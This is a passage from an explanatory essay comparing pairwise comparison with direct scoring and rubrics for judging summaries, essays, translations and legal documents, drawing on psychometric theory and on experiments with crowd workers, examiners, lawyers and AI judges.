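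With an anchor, the editor still makes an absolute judgment, but only once per article instead of once per summary. An evaluation with 100 articles needs 100 anchors, unless judges can sensibly compare summaries of different articles.

The anchor should also be close in quality to the outputs. If a summary beats it every time, the summary is probably above the bar, but the result doesn't show how far above, because a 100% win share corresponds to an infinite gap. Tsukida and Gupta describe a common fix that moves half a win from the winner to the loser. A summary that wins 10 out of 10 comparisons then gets a quality of 2.9, and one that wins 100 out of 100 gets 5.3, so the estimate depends heavily on the number of comparisons.

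Thurstone later looked for a way to find a true zero from comparisons alone. His 1952 lecture in *The Measurement of Value* describes an experiment that asked people whether they would rather receive birthday presents A and B together or present C alone. If two presents together are worth the sum of their separate values, the answers determine the point at which a present is worth nothing. This method doesn't work for summaries, because a second summary of the same article adds little to the first.

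A direct score gives an absolute level without an anchor, but that level is reliable only to the extent that the judges understand the scale in the same way.

### Ordering two summaries

If the evaluator only wants to know which summary is better, the missing zero doesn't matter, and accuracy depends on the noise. Suppose two summaries differ by 0.5 in latent quality, and a judge's score for each is its quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, and the better summary gets the higher score with probability Φ(0.5/1.41), or 64%. If the same judge compares the summaries directly, with an error whose standard deviation is only 0.7, it picks the better one with probability Φ(0.5/0.7), or 76%.

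The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration, but Thurstone's formula shows how comparison noise could be that low. If each impression has a standard deviation of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.75, then σ² = 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and σ is 0.71. Thurstone suggests the judge's mood as one source of such a correlation. A judge who feels generous sees more merit than usual in both specimens, and this effect cancels out when the judge compares them.

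Thurstone also describes an opposite effect, in which an unusually good specimen can make the one beside it look worse. This makes the correlation negative and increases the noise. He expected the effect to be slight for complex things such as handwriting, and thought it safe to assume zero correlation for them. On that assumption, σ is 1.41 in this example, and comparing is no more accurate than scoring.

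A comparison also provides less information than two scores, because it shows which summary won but not by how much. The loss appears when the evaluator combines several judgments, for example by taking the majority vote of nine raters' comparisons instead of averaging their scores for each summary.

| Method | Chance that one rater orders the summaries correctly | Chance that nine raters do |
|---|---|---|
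| Scores with a noise of 1 each | 64% | 86% |
| Comparison with a noise of 1.41 | 64% | 81% |
| Comparison with a noise of 0.7 | 76% | 96% |

When a single rater is equally accurate with either method, nine raters together are more accurate with scores than with a majority vote on comparisons. With scores, one rater's large lead for the better summary can outweigh several small errors by others, whereas a majority vote counts every rater equally. In the last row, comparisons are less noisy, which more than makes up for losing the size of each rater's lead, and they require 9 answers instead of 18.

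Real scales also round the judge's impression. Suppose the two summaries have qualities of 3.5 and 3.0, and the judge, still with a noise of 1, gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5. The better summary now scores higher 50% of the time and lower 24%, and the remaining 26% are ties. If a coin toss settles the ties, the order is right 63% of the time, compared with 64% without rounding, so rounding barely reduces accuracy for a judge this noisy.

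Precise judges lose much more accuracy to rounding. If two summaries have qualities of 3.3 and 2.8 and the judge's noise is only 0.2, unrounded scores would put them in the right order 96% of the time. With whole points, both summaries get a 3 in 78% of cases, and accuracy drops to 61% when ties are broken by coin toss. A judge with no noise would give both a 3 every time. Averaging more of that judge's scores would never separate the summaries, but a finer scale or a comparison would.

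### Why comparing is not the same as scoring twice

Comparing outputs directly can give a better estimate of their quality than scoring them, even though sorting scores into a ranking loses information. The ranking isn't enough to recover the scores, and the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that no manipulation of data can add information about the thing being estimated. But this limit doesn't apply when a judge compares two summaries directly, because the judge works from the summaries rather than from their scores.

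Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, explain why this doesn't follow. The inequality applies to processing a single set of data, but sorting a judge's scores and asking the judge to compare produce two different sets, each with its own errors. In most of their seven experiments with crowd workers, direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores. Their explanation is that people don't compare two things by first scoring each.

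Scoring requires the extra step of translating an impression into a number, and people do this differently. Tsukida and Gupta point out that a 3 from one person may not mean the same as a 3 from another. A strict rater might give the better of two summaries a 3 while a lenient rater gives the worse one a 4, even though either rater would have picked the better one in a comparison. Thurstone preferred comparisons because people vary so much in how freely they use superlatives.

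An evaluator can remove some of this error without comparisons. If every rater scores both summaries, subtracting each rater's average score cancels constant strictness or leniency. Comparison therefore has its clearest advantage over direct scoring when different raters score different outputs, or when a rater's standard shifts between outputs.

### When comparison gives the lower error

Shah and colleagues also asked how much lower the noise of comparisons has to be before they give better estimates of latent quality. Their theorem assumes *d* outputs and a total of *n* judgments, spread evenly over the outputs for scoring and over all pairs for comparison. It concerns the average squared error per output in the worst case, when the evaluator uses the best possible method of estimation. For scores, this error is

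(score noise)² × *d* / *n*

Each output gets *n*/*d* scores, and averaging them divides the squared noise by that number. For comparisons in Thurstone's model, the error has no exact formula, but when *n* is large enough it lies between

0.0008κ × (comparison noise)² × *d* / *n*

and

(5/κ²) × (comparison noise)² × *d* / *n*

The number κ depends on how far apart the outputs may be. If no quality is further than *B* from the average, the largest possible gap is 2*B*, and

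κ = Φ(2*B*/σ) × (1 − Φ(2*B*/σ))

This quantity is the chance that the better of two outputs wins when the gap between them is as large as possible, multiplied by the chance of an upset, in which the worse output wins. It is close to its maximum of 1/4 when all the outputs are nearly equal and approaches zero as upsets become very rare. The size of a gap is estimated from how often upsets happen. If one output always wins, the results look the same whether it is somewhat better or vastly better.

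The factor *d*/*n* appears in every formula, so it cancels when the evaluator compares the methods. Provided there are enough judgments, whether comparing or scoring is better therefore depends on the two noise levels and the spread of the qualities, not on the number of outputs or judgments. This wasn't obvious in advance, since a comparison yields one bit while a score can take many values.

The constants 0.0008 and 5 are so far apart that the theorem doesn't settle most real cases. Even with κ at 1/4, the score noise must be more than about 9 times the comparison noise to guarantee that comparison is better, and the comparison noise must be more than about 70 times the score noise to guarantee that scoring is better. If *B* and σ are both 1, κ falls to 0.022, and the score noise must be about 100 times the comparison noise to guarantee that comparison is better. In the example of the two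 summaries, the score noise was only 1.4 times the comparison noise, so the theorem doesn't determine which method is better there.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extends the analysis to a broader class of models that includes Bradley–Terry. It keeps the same kind of rule, with a middle zone where neither method is provably better, and leaves the exact boundary to future work.

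The 2014 paper recommends running a pilot first. The evaluator collects a few scores and a few comparisons on items whose true values are known, then measures the noise of each method before choosing one. Summaries have no true values, but an evaluator could use averages of many scores instead. If two summaries average 3.5 and 3.0 and the first wins 76% of comparisons, the comparison noise is 0.5/0.71 = 0.7 points, which the evaluator can compare with the spread of the individual scores. But this assumes the averaged scores are accurate, which is part of what the pilot is meant to test. Repeated judgments also reveal random noise but not a bias that all the judges share.

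### How many judgments each method needs

Scoring each of 50 outputs once takes 50 judgments. Comparing all pairs takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225, or 2,450 if the judge sees each pair in both orders as a check on position bias. If an AI judge rereads a 1,000-word article for every judgment and each summary is 100 words, it reads 55,000 words to score all 50 summaries and 2.94 million to compare every pair in both orders, about 53 times as many.

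These figures overstate the disadvantage of comparison because they assume each output is scored only once but compared with 49 opponents. With 2,450 judgments, an evaluator could score every output 49 times, which would reduce the noise considerably if the errors varied from one score to the next. Shah and colleagues' theorem shows no extra penalty for comparing a large set when both methods use the same number of judgments.

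The evaluator also doesn't have to compare every pair. Bradley's condition for a partial design is that it must be connected, which means that however the outputs are split into two groups, at least one comparison is between an output in one group and an output in the other. Without such a comparison, the results couldn't show which group is better. The taste test left out one pair of versions and still met the condition.

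Some connected designs are much better than others. Shah and colleagues worked out how the error grows with the number of outputs when the total number of judgments is fixed.

| Design for 50 outputs | Different pairs | Growth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,225 | Slowest possible |
| One output against all the others | 49 | Slowest possible |
| Each output against four others, with the pairs well spread | 100 | Slowest possible |
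| A chain: 1 against 2, 2 against 3, and so on | 49 | Faster |

In the chain, the estimated gap between the first output and the last is the sum of 49 smaller gaps, and their errors add up. If every output is compared with the same reference, the estimate for any pair combines only two gaps. That reference can also be the anchor, so one set of comparisons can provide both the ranking and the absolute level. The designs in the first three rows may still differ in accuracy by a constant factor. Comparisons with a reference that nearly always wins or loses also provide little information about the gaps between the other outputs.

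Sorting is another way to reduce the number of comparisons. Merge sort, a common algorithm, combines short ranked lists into longer ones by comparing their top items, and it can rank 50 outputs with at most 237 comparisons. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces PAIRS, a method for AI judges based on merge sort. For very large sets, PAIRS ranks a sample first and then places each remaining output by comparing it with the middle of the sample, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. Sorting saves work by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. One wrong judgment can therefore misplace an output, and the algorithm may never make the comparison that would expose the mistake. When the AI judge is uncertain about a pair, PAIRS can keep both orders and later choose the ranking that better fits the judge's answers.

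### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The assumption behind sorting can fail. Suppose three summaries of the recall article differ in this way:

| | Coverage | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Summary B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Summary C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A judge who prefers whichever summary is better in two of the three respects will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The same cycle can arise across several judges even if each has a consistent ranking. If one judge ranks the summaries by coverage, another by accuracy and a third by brevity, a majority will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

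No set of latent qualities can reproduce this result, because A's quality would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If each summary wins 70% of its comparisons against the one it usually beats, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same quality and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every comparison. A rubric that awards 3, 2 and 1 points for best, middle and worst would also tie them, at 6 points each. Direct scores can never form a cycle, because any three numbers can be ranked, with ties if some are equal. The scores therefore look more orderly even when the preferences themselves form a cycle, as they do in the table.

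A cycle in a single round of comparisons is weak evidence of such preferences, because noise can produce one too. If the judge tosses a coin for each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. Position bias can also produce a cycle. A judge who always picks the first summary will do so if A appears before B, B before C and C before A. Judging each pair in both orders exposes position bias, and repeating the comparisons shows whether the cycle persists.

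When cycles persist, the evaluator can look for the ranking that agrees best with all the results, but Liu and colleagues note that no known algorithm finds it quickly for large sets. Finding out why the single number fails can be more useful. Bradley compares the model's predicted wins with the observed ones and reports that the model usually fits data from food and consumer testing well. When it doesn't, one or more items often have a characteristic that the others lack, and judges may be responding to it whenever it appears in a pair.

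## Experiments with people who compared and scored

Whether comparing beats scoring depends on how noisy each method is, which only experiments can measure. Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. Five of the tasks had right answers, such as the distance between two American cities. To compare the methods, the researchers converted each scorer's numbers into pairwise choices, counting a tie as half an error.

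| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% (disagreement) | 27% (disagreement) | 105 s | 185 s |
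| Quality of product taglines | 29% (disagreement) | 31% (disagreement) | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing produced less error than scoring in every task. The gap was widest for city distances, where the scorers' numbers put pairs in the right order only slightly more often than chance. Differences in how strictly people used the scale can't explain this, because the researchers compared each person's numbers only with that person's other numbers, so someone who doubled every distance would still get the order right.

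Of the seven tasks, judging taglines is the most like judging summaries, and the gain there was only two percentage points. With about 50 people using each method, a difference that small could easily be chance. Taglines also have no right answer, so "error" here means only that people disagreed.

Comparing also took less time, but one comparison covers two items, so part of the saving probably comes from people giving fewer answers. The saving was smallest for taglines, at 27%. People have to read the text with either method, and a summary takes longer to read than a tagline.

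For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five people at a time and estimated the true values. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately than scores in all three. For spelling mistakes, however, the values estimated from comparisons were no more accurate than those estimated from scores, with average squared errors of 0.358 for comparing and 0.350 for scoring.

### Which quality the raters judge

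The benefit of comparing machine-written texts depends on what raters are judging. In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), Belz and Kow tried both methods on three kinds of text: Wikipedia introductions in which software had chosen how to refer to people, for instance by name or by pronoun; wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs; and short descriptions that pick out one item from a set of pictures. Raters judged the clarity and fluency of each text. Those who compared texts moved a slider towards the better one, and further if their preference was stronger.

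The table gives the raters' agreement as Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

| Text | Clarity, scored | Clarity, compared | Fluency, scored | Fluency, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Wind forecasts | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Picture descriptions | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

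Comparing texts improved agreement on clarity in all three cases but made little difference to agreement on fluency. Belz and Kow suspect that raters of the Wikipedia texts found clarity harder to score on a scale than fluency, and that having a second text to compare with largely removed this difficulty.

They also report that comparisons usually revealed more statistically significant differences between systems. Some of this is due to extra data. For the picture descriptions, 28 people made 3,136 comparisons, while 8 people gave scores in 896 trials. Only the Wikipedia experiments had equal numbers of trials, 300 each. In those, comparisons revealed more differences in clarity than scores did (26 of a possible 45, against 19) but fewer in fluency (24 against 27). The forecast experiments also used different kinds of judges, with university staff scoring and linguistics students comparing.

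Raters scored the picture descriptions on a slider with no numbers, and they used it very differently from one another. The rater had a larger effect on the clarity scores than the system that wrote the description. In the comparisons, the rater had no significant effect on clarity. Subtracting each rater's average score would also have removed some of the variation between raters.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found a similar split for news summaries. They used 100 articles, each with four machine-written summaries and one reference summary. Crowd workers either scored each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked an article's five summaries from best to worst, without ties. They judged coherence in one pair of studies and repetition in another.

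For coherence, ranking raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.22 to 0.43 and took less of the raters' time to produce a stable result. For repetition, it lowered alpha from 0.27 to 0.18. Most of the repetition scores were 7, meaning the summary didn't repeat itself at all, so raters who had to rank five such summaries often ordered them arbitrarily. Some told the researchers this made the summaries hard to rank. Allowing ties might have solved the problem.

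Part of the gain for coherence may arise because some raters are stricter than others, which lowers alpha for scores but not for rankings. Converting each rater's scores into ranks would remove this effect without anyone comparing summaries directly, though summaries given the same score would remain tied.

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had 28 creative professionals judge AI-made web pages, app designs, images and videos. For each prompt, a rater first compared the outputs of four models in all six pairs, choosing by preference alone, and then scored each output from 1 to 5 on whether it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. Raters consistently agreed more on following the prompt than on looks.

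Agreement between raters also changed with the stage of the work. For advertising images, Kendall's W rose from 0.35 for first ideas to 0.55 for nearly finished work, where raters paid more attention to things they could check, such as typography. For web pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the last stage, all four models were producing pages that worked, with average scores between 3.9 and 4.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 still won 60% of its comparisons. Comparing therefore separated pages with nearly equal scores, though raters increasingly explained these choices by personal taste.

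This design can't show which method is more reliable. Raters always compared before scoring, so they had already seen all the alternatives when they scored, and only the scoring came with a rubric.

### How often people agree about summaries

The largest of these collections of human judgments comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a model to write better summaries. They chose comparisons over scores based on earlier research and did not test the two methods against each other.

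The raters had far more preparation than crowd workers usually get. They trained on shared examples, received feedback and could discuss difficult cases in a chat room. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post might miss. In one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, or only about 0.46 after correcting for chance. Since the researchers had defined the task and still disagreed with each other about as often as the raters disagreed with them, poor raters were probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

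In this study, raters answered the question "Which summary is better?" using a written list of six qualities, which began with whether the summary captures the essence of the post and ended with style. Qualities near the top counted for more, but raters got no fixed rule for trading one off against another and were told they would learn this through practice.

The same team also had raters score summaries from 1 to 7, and had trouble defining the levels. On the accuracy scale, a summary with even a small unsupported statement could get at most 5, and a 7 meant no incorrect or misleading statements. That left 6 without an obvious meaning, and the instructions referred confused raters to a list of frequently asked questions.

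Comparing long summaries can be harder still. *A Novel ILP Framework for Summarizing Content with High Lexical Variety* (2018) describes an experiment in which people compared machine-written summaries on a five-point preference scale. The summaries covered camera, film and peer reviews and were roughly 200 words each. Individual answers sometimes matched the majority less than 45.7% of the time, the rate expected from random clicking. This may be because readers have to remember two long texts with different omissions and decide which omissions matter more.

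### Better judgments of essays, or more of them?

In education, pairwise comparison is called comparative judgment. Examiners decide which of two essays is better, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their decisions into scores. Alastair Pollitt proposed the method in 2004 as an alternative to marking. Pollitt (2012) argues in *Comparative judgement for assessment* that it restores the overall evaluation that people presumably relied on before marking became common about two centuries ago. On this view, adding up many small judgments makes marks more consistent but fails to capture the quality of the work as a whole.

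Supporters of pairwise comparison point to its high reliability. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. Such figures require many judgments, whereas an ordinary exam essay usually gets one mark from one examiner. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37.

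In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher studied 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. One group of examiners had compared the essays in random pairs. In a separate study, 17 other examiners had each marked every essay out of 40. Benton and Gallacher replaced each real comparison with one based on a marker's scores. If the marker had given the first essay 28 and the second 25, the first essay won. They then checked how well each set of scores matched the same students' results in other English assessments.

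| Scores from | Judgments per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with English coursework | Correlation with English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
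| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The adjustment corrects for how severe each marker is and how widely they spread their marks. It closed a third to a half of the gap between a single mark and the real comparisons. Rebuilt comparisons did about as well as real ones, so Benton and Gallacher conclude that putting two essays side by side does not in itself improve judgment. They attribute the benefit to collecting many judgments and combining them with a statistical model.

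The time per judgment was not equal, however. Software recorded an average of 3.5 minutes for a real comparison. A mark took about 7 minutes, so the two marks behind a rebuilt comparison took about 14. If these figures are right, examiners who compared did equally well in a quarter of the time. (The 7 minutes is a rough estimate from a questionnaire, in which markers recalled how long they had spent on this essay and a shorter question together.)

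Individual comparisons were quick, but comparing didn't save time overall, because each comparison produces only a winner. The real comparisons took 23.5 minutes per essay and predicted the other results no better than two adjusted marks, which took 14 minutes. The table also shows that converting marks into wins loses information. An average of 17 marks had a correlation of 0.66 with coursework, while wins based on 13.4 marks per essay had a correlation of only 0.56.

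With only about 125 students in each correlation, differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance. The examiners who compared also had an advantage over the 17 markers, because only the examiners had experience of marking this exam paper. Results for other subjects may differ. *Comparative Judgement is a better predictor of marks than marking!* (Wheadon, 2018) cites a study of history exams by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, in which comparison matched the reliability of single marking after four judgments per script and of double marking after five. The post appeared on the blog of No More Marking, whose website the examiners in Benton and Gallacher's data had used for their comparisons.

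Comparative judgment changes how many essays judges see at once, and it also removes the detailed mark scheme. Walland and Benton told their judges that a gut reaction was fine. The time this saves could be used to collect several quick scores per essay. Earlier research that Walland and Benton cite found that several markers giving overall impressions could be more reliable than one marker using a detailed scheme. Benton and Gallacher suggest testing intuitive scores from 1 to 10, adjusted for each marker.

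According to the *Editorial* (2022) of an issue of Cambridge's journal *Research Matters*, some judges could only decide between two scripts by marking both, even after being told not to. Shah and colleagues' explanation that people compare without scoring first doesn't hold for these judges.

The figure of 0.97 is also too high because Whitehouse and Pollitt used an adaptive method, in which software chooses each new pair based on earlier results. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other winners, and can keep its high place by beating only half of them. The final scores therefore spread out more than the essays' real quality does, and the usual formula counts the extra spread as reliability. On Benton and Gallacher's essays, the adaptive method had a reported reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairing. Yet the adaptive scores correlated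 less well with the students' other results (0.51 and 0.58) than the scores from random pairing did (0.57 and 0.61).

### Why machine translation went back to scores

Machine translation has the longest record of switching between methods. Its researchers hold an annual contest, now called WMT, in which people judge competing systems. At first the judges scored translations for fluency and faithfulness to the original on five-point scales. They agreed with each other so little that the organisers replaced the scales with rankings in 2008.

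The organisers used rankings until 2016. Rankings showed which system had won that year but not how good its translations were, and more entrants meant more pairs to compare. In 2016 the organisers also tried scores from 0 to 100, which put the systems in a very similar order, and in 2017 they made scores the official method. To deal with the old problems with scoring, they adjusted for each rater's use of the scale, included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters and averaged many scores per system.

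As translation systems improved, crowd workers' scores no longer reliably separated the best systems from human translators. So in 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark every error in a translation and label its type and severity. The researchers then added up the errors to get a score, counting a major error five times as much as a minor one. These scores ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd's scores and put human translations clearly ahead. WMT adopted error marking for parts of its evaluation the same year.

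None of these changes isolated the effect of the method, since the organisers often changed the raters and the statistics too. Error marking also suits translation better than summarisation. The original sentence determines most of what a translation should say, so a professional can point to the wrong word. But a summary has to leave out most of the article, and readers disagree about which omissions are errors.

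### What agreement says about quality

Many of these studies measure success by agreement between raters, but agreement depends heavily on which outputs the raters see. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when one came from an earlier model and the other from a person, because the second kind of pair was easier to judge. An evaluator can therefore raise agreement just by choosing easier pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns against maximising agreement, because a model can learn only superficial things from such pairs.

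A study can still be useful when its raters agree little, because random disagreements largely cancel out in an average over many people. When Steen and Markert split their data into halves with different raters and different articles, the systems' average coherence scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96, although alpha for individual summaries was only 0.22.

Differences between raters don't cancel out if the same few people judge everything, because each rater may consistently favour certain systems. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which three raters judged all the summaries and the systems were equally good. Standard significance tests still found a difference about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For comparing systems on a fixed budget, they recommend using more articles and more raters, with one judgment per summary, rather than collecting several judgments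 of the same summary.

Disagreement can also reflect stable differences in taste. Suppose 60% of readers always prefer a short summary and 40% always prefer a fuller one. Two readers picked at random will agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Asking the same readers again would distinguish taste from guessing, because only readers with firm tastes would consistently repeat their answers. Hopkins and colleagues argue that evaluators should report such differences instead of averaging them away, because a model can't satisfy both groups with one style.

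Judges may agree closely because the same irrelevant feature sways them. Benton and Gallacher mention a 1996 study of English speaking tests in which judges comparing videos were partly influenced by the candidates' attractiveness and nationality. In their own data, Benton and Gallacher found that essay length had the same relationship with comparison results as with ordinary marks. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, raters preferred the largest trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, and correcting for length reduced this to about 65%. Whether that five-point difference reflects bias is debatable, because a longer summary can also tell the reader more.

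Agreement with an expert has limits as a standard too. The principal examiner, who was in charge of marking the English paper, also marked all 150 essays. Those marks correlated at 0.61 and 0.69 with the students' other results, compared with 0.66 and 0.74 for the average of the 17 markers who had never marked the paper before. An evaluator who counted every departure from the principal examiner's marks as an error would have penalized the average, even though it predicted the other results better.

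## An experiment with lawyers on legal work

In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers judge legal documents better by comparing them or by scoring them with a rubric. They had a language model write documents at three intended levels of quality, then checked which method brought the lawyers closer to the intended order. This standard doesn't rely on agreement between raters or on an expert's marks, neither of which can show which method judges better.

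### Documents written to differ in quality

Court results can't be relied on as a true score for legal writing. In a June 2026 talk about the study, Yang and colleagues considered ranking the two sides' briefs in a case by how often the judge cited each one, but a judge may cite one brief more because that side had better facts or because of the judge's own preferences. Decisions on appeal have similar problems.

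The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a collection that the legal AI company Harvey had published with a rubric for each task. Sixteen tasks concern business transactions and 14 concern litigation. One task is to identify which clauses of a services agreement a change of control would trigger, and another is to write questions for potential jurors. The rubrics have between 2 and 26 criteria.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the documents from one prompt template, with the same rules on headings, tables and layout. Only the quality profile changed. It listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment, and nuance) and set them all to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level, so that one unusually good or bad text would not decide the result.

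A partner at a large law firm found the differences plausible. When GPT-5.4 compared two documents for the same task, it preferred the excellent one to the good one 69% of the time, and the good one to the intermediate one 67% of the time. The levels therefore reflect the instructions the model was given more than the quality of each text. Some "intermediate" documents may be better than the "good" ones for the same task, so even a perfect judge might not always match the intended order. Because GPT-5.4 made this check by comparing documents, the results may also favour differences that show up side by side.

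### What the lawyers did

Eleven of the 51 lawyers worked at two large US firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Their median experience was ten years. Each lawyer went through the tasks in random order and saw three documents per task, one from each level. On one task, the lawyer scored the three documents with Harvey's rubric. On the next, the lawyer chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. The methods kept alternating, so no lawyer used both on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours.

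| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the judgments on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

In the second row, the rubric figure comes from comparing the scores one lawyer gave to two documents, with a tie counting as half right. The gap in that row is 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

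Judging three documents takes three scores or three pairwise comparisons, and the comparisons took less than half as long. With six documents, the two methods would take about the same time, because comparing every pair requires fifteen comparisons, while scoring requires only six scores.

### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

The two accuracy figures come from the same judgments. To get the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task, using a Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons and averages for the rubric scores. Pooling turns a modest individual advantage into a large one. About 17 lawyers compared the documents for each task. If each is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 17 will be right 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only 64% of the time.

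The actual results are close to this. Each of the 30 tasks has three pairs of levels, which makes 90 pairs in total. The pooled comparisons put 82 of them (91%) in the intended order. The average rubric scores put only 51 (57%) in that order, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

With only three levels per task, the correlation also changes in large steps. Without ties, Spearman's coefficient for three items can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect ranking lowers a task's coefficient from 1 to 0.5.

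The correlation of 0.908 therefore depends partly on how many lawyers took part. Yang and colleagues point out that even lawyers who were right only 51% of the time would push it towards 1 if there were enough of them. The correlation is useful for ranking AI systems from many judgments, but someone who asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts should expect a figure closer to 66.9%.

Pooling helps rubric scores only if the average score rises with the intended quality. If a rubric measures something else, adding lawyers only makes that measurement more precise. *SoK* reports moderate agreement (0.44) between lawyers who used the rubrics. This suggests that the rubric scores reflected real features of the documents, though mostly not the ones the prompts had varied.

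### Ties on most criteria

Yang and colleagues also compared scores on individual criteria. Excellent documents scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of these comparisons, the same in 75.4% and lower in 10.5%. The results for the other pairs of levels were nearly the same.

One likely reason is that a document can meet many of the criteria just by mentioning something. The rubric for a task about a witness's testimony, for example, awards points for particular phrases from the transcript. Two documents can both contain these phrases even if only one explains why they matter. The lawyers' total scores were spread over the whole range, so they weren't simply giving everything high marks.

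### AI judges and penalty points

Eight AI judges assessed the same documents with both methods, and all eight matched the intended order more often when comparing documents than when scoring them. Here are the results for five of the judges, with the lawyers' results for reference.

| Judge | Comparisons in the intended order | Rubric scores in the intended order |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
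| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

The two Claude models may have had an advantage because another Claude model wrote the documents, possibly with a similar standard for "excellent". But Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much better than the lawyers. The models may be better judges than the lawyers, or just better at detecting traces of the prompt.

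For most of the AI judges, rubric scores were in the intended order less than half the time. Harvey's rubrics subtract points for each instance of certain faults, and these penalties explain much of GPT-5.4's result.

| Intended level | Points earned | Points subtracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The better documents earned more points but also lost more, so the totals were nearly equal. Without the penalties, GPT-5.4's average rubric scores put 64 of the 90 pairs of levels in the intended order, up from 33. Its pooled comparisons also got 64 right. For this judge, comparison did better in the pooled results because of the penalty rule, which an evaluator could change while still using rubrics.

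The rule isn't clearly wrong, though. A fuller document contains more claims, so it can contain more mistakes, and a penalty for each mistake can lower its score even if its error rate is low. But if the "excellent" documents really did contain more errors, a client might prefer the "intermediate" ones, and the better-sounding documents would deserve their lower scores. Settling this would take an independent count of the errors.

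Penalties don't explain the lawyers' results. With penalties removed, the lawyers' rubric scores put 54 pairs in the intended order instead of 51, still far fewer than the 82 for pairwise comparison.

### How much of the advantage was length

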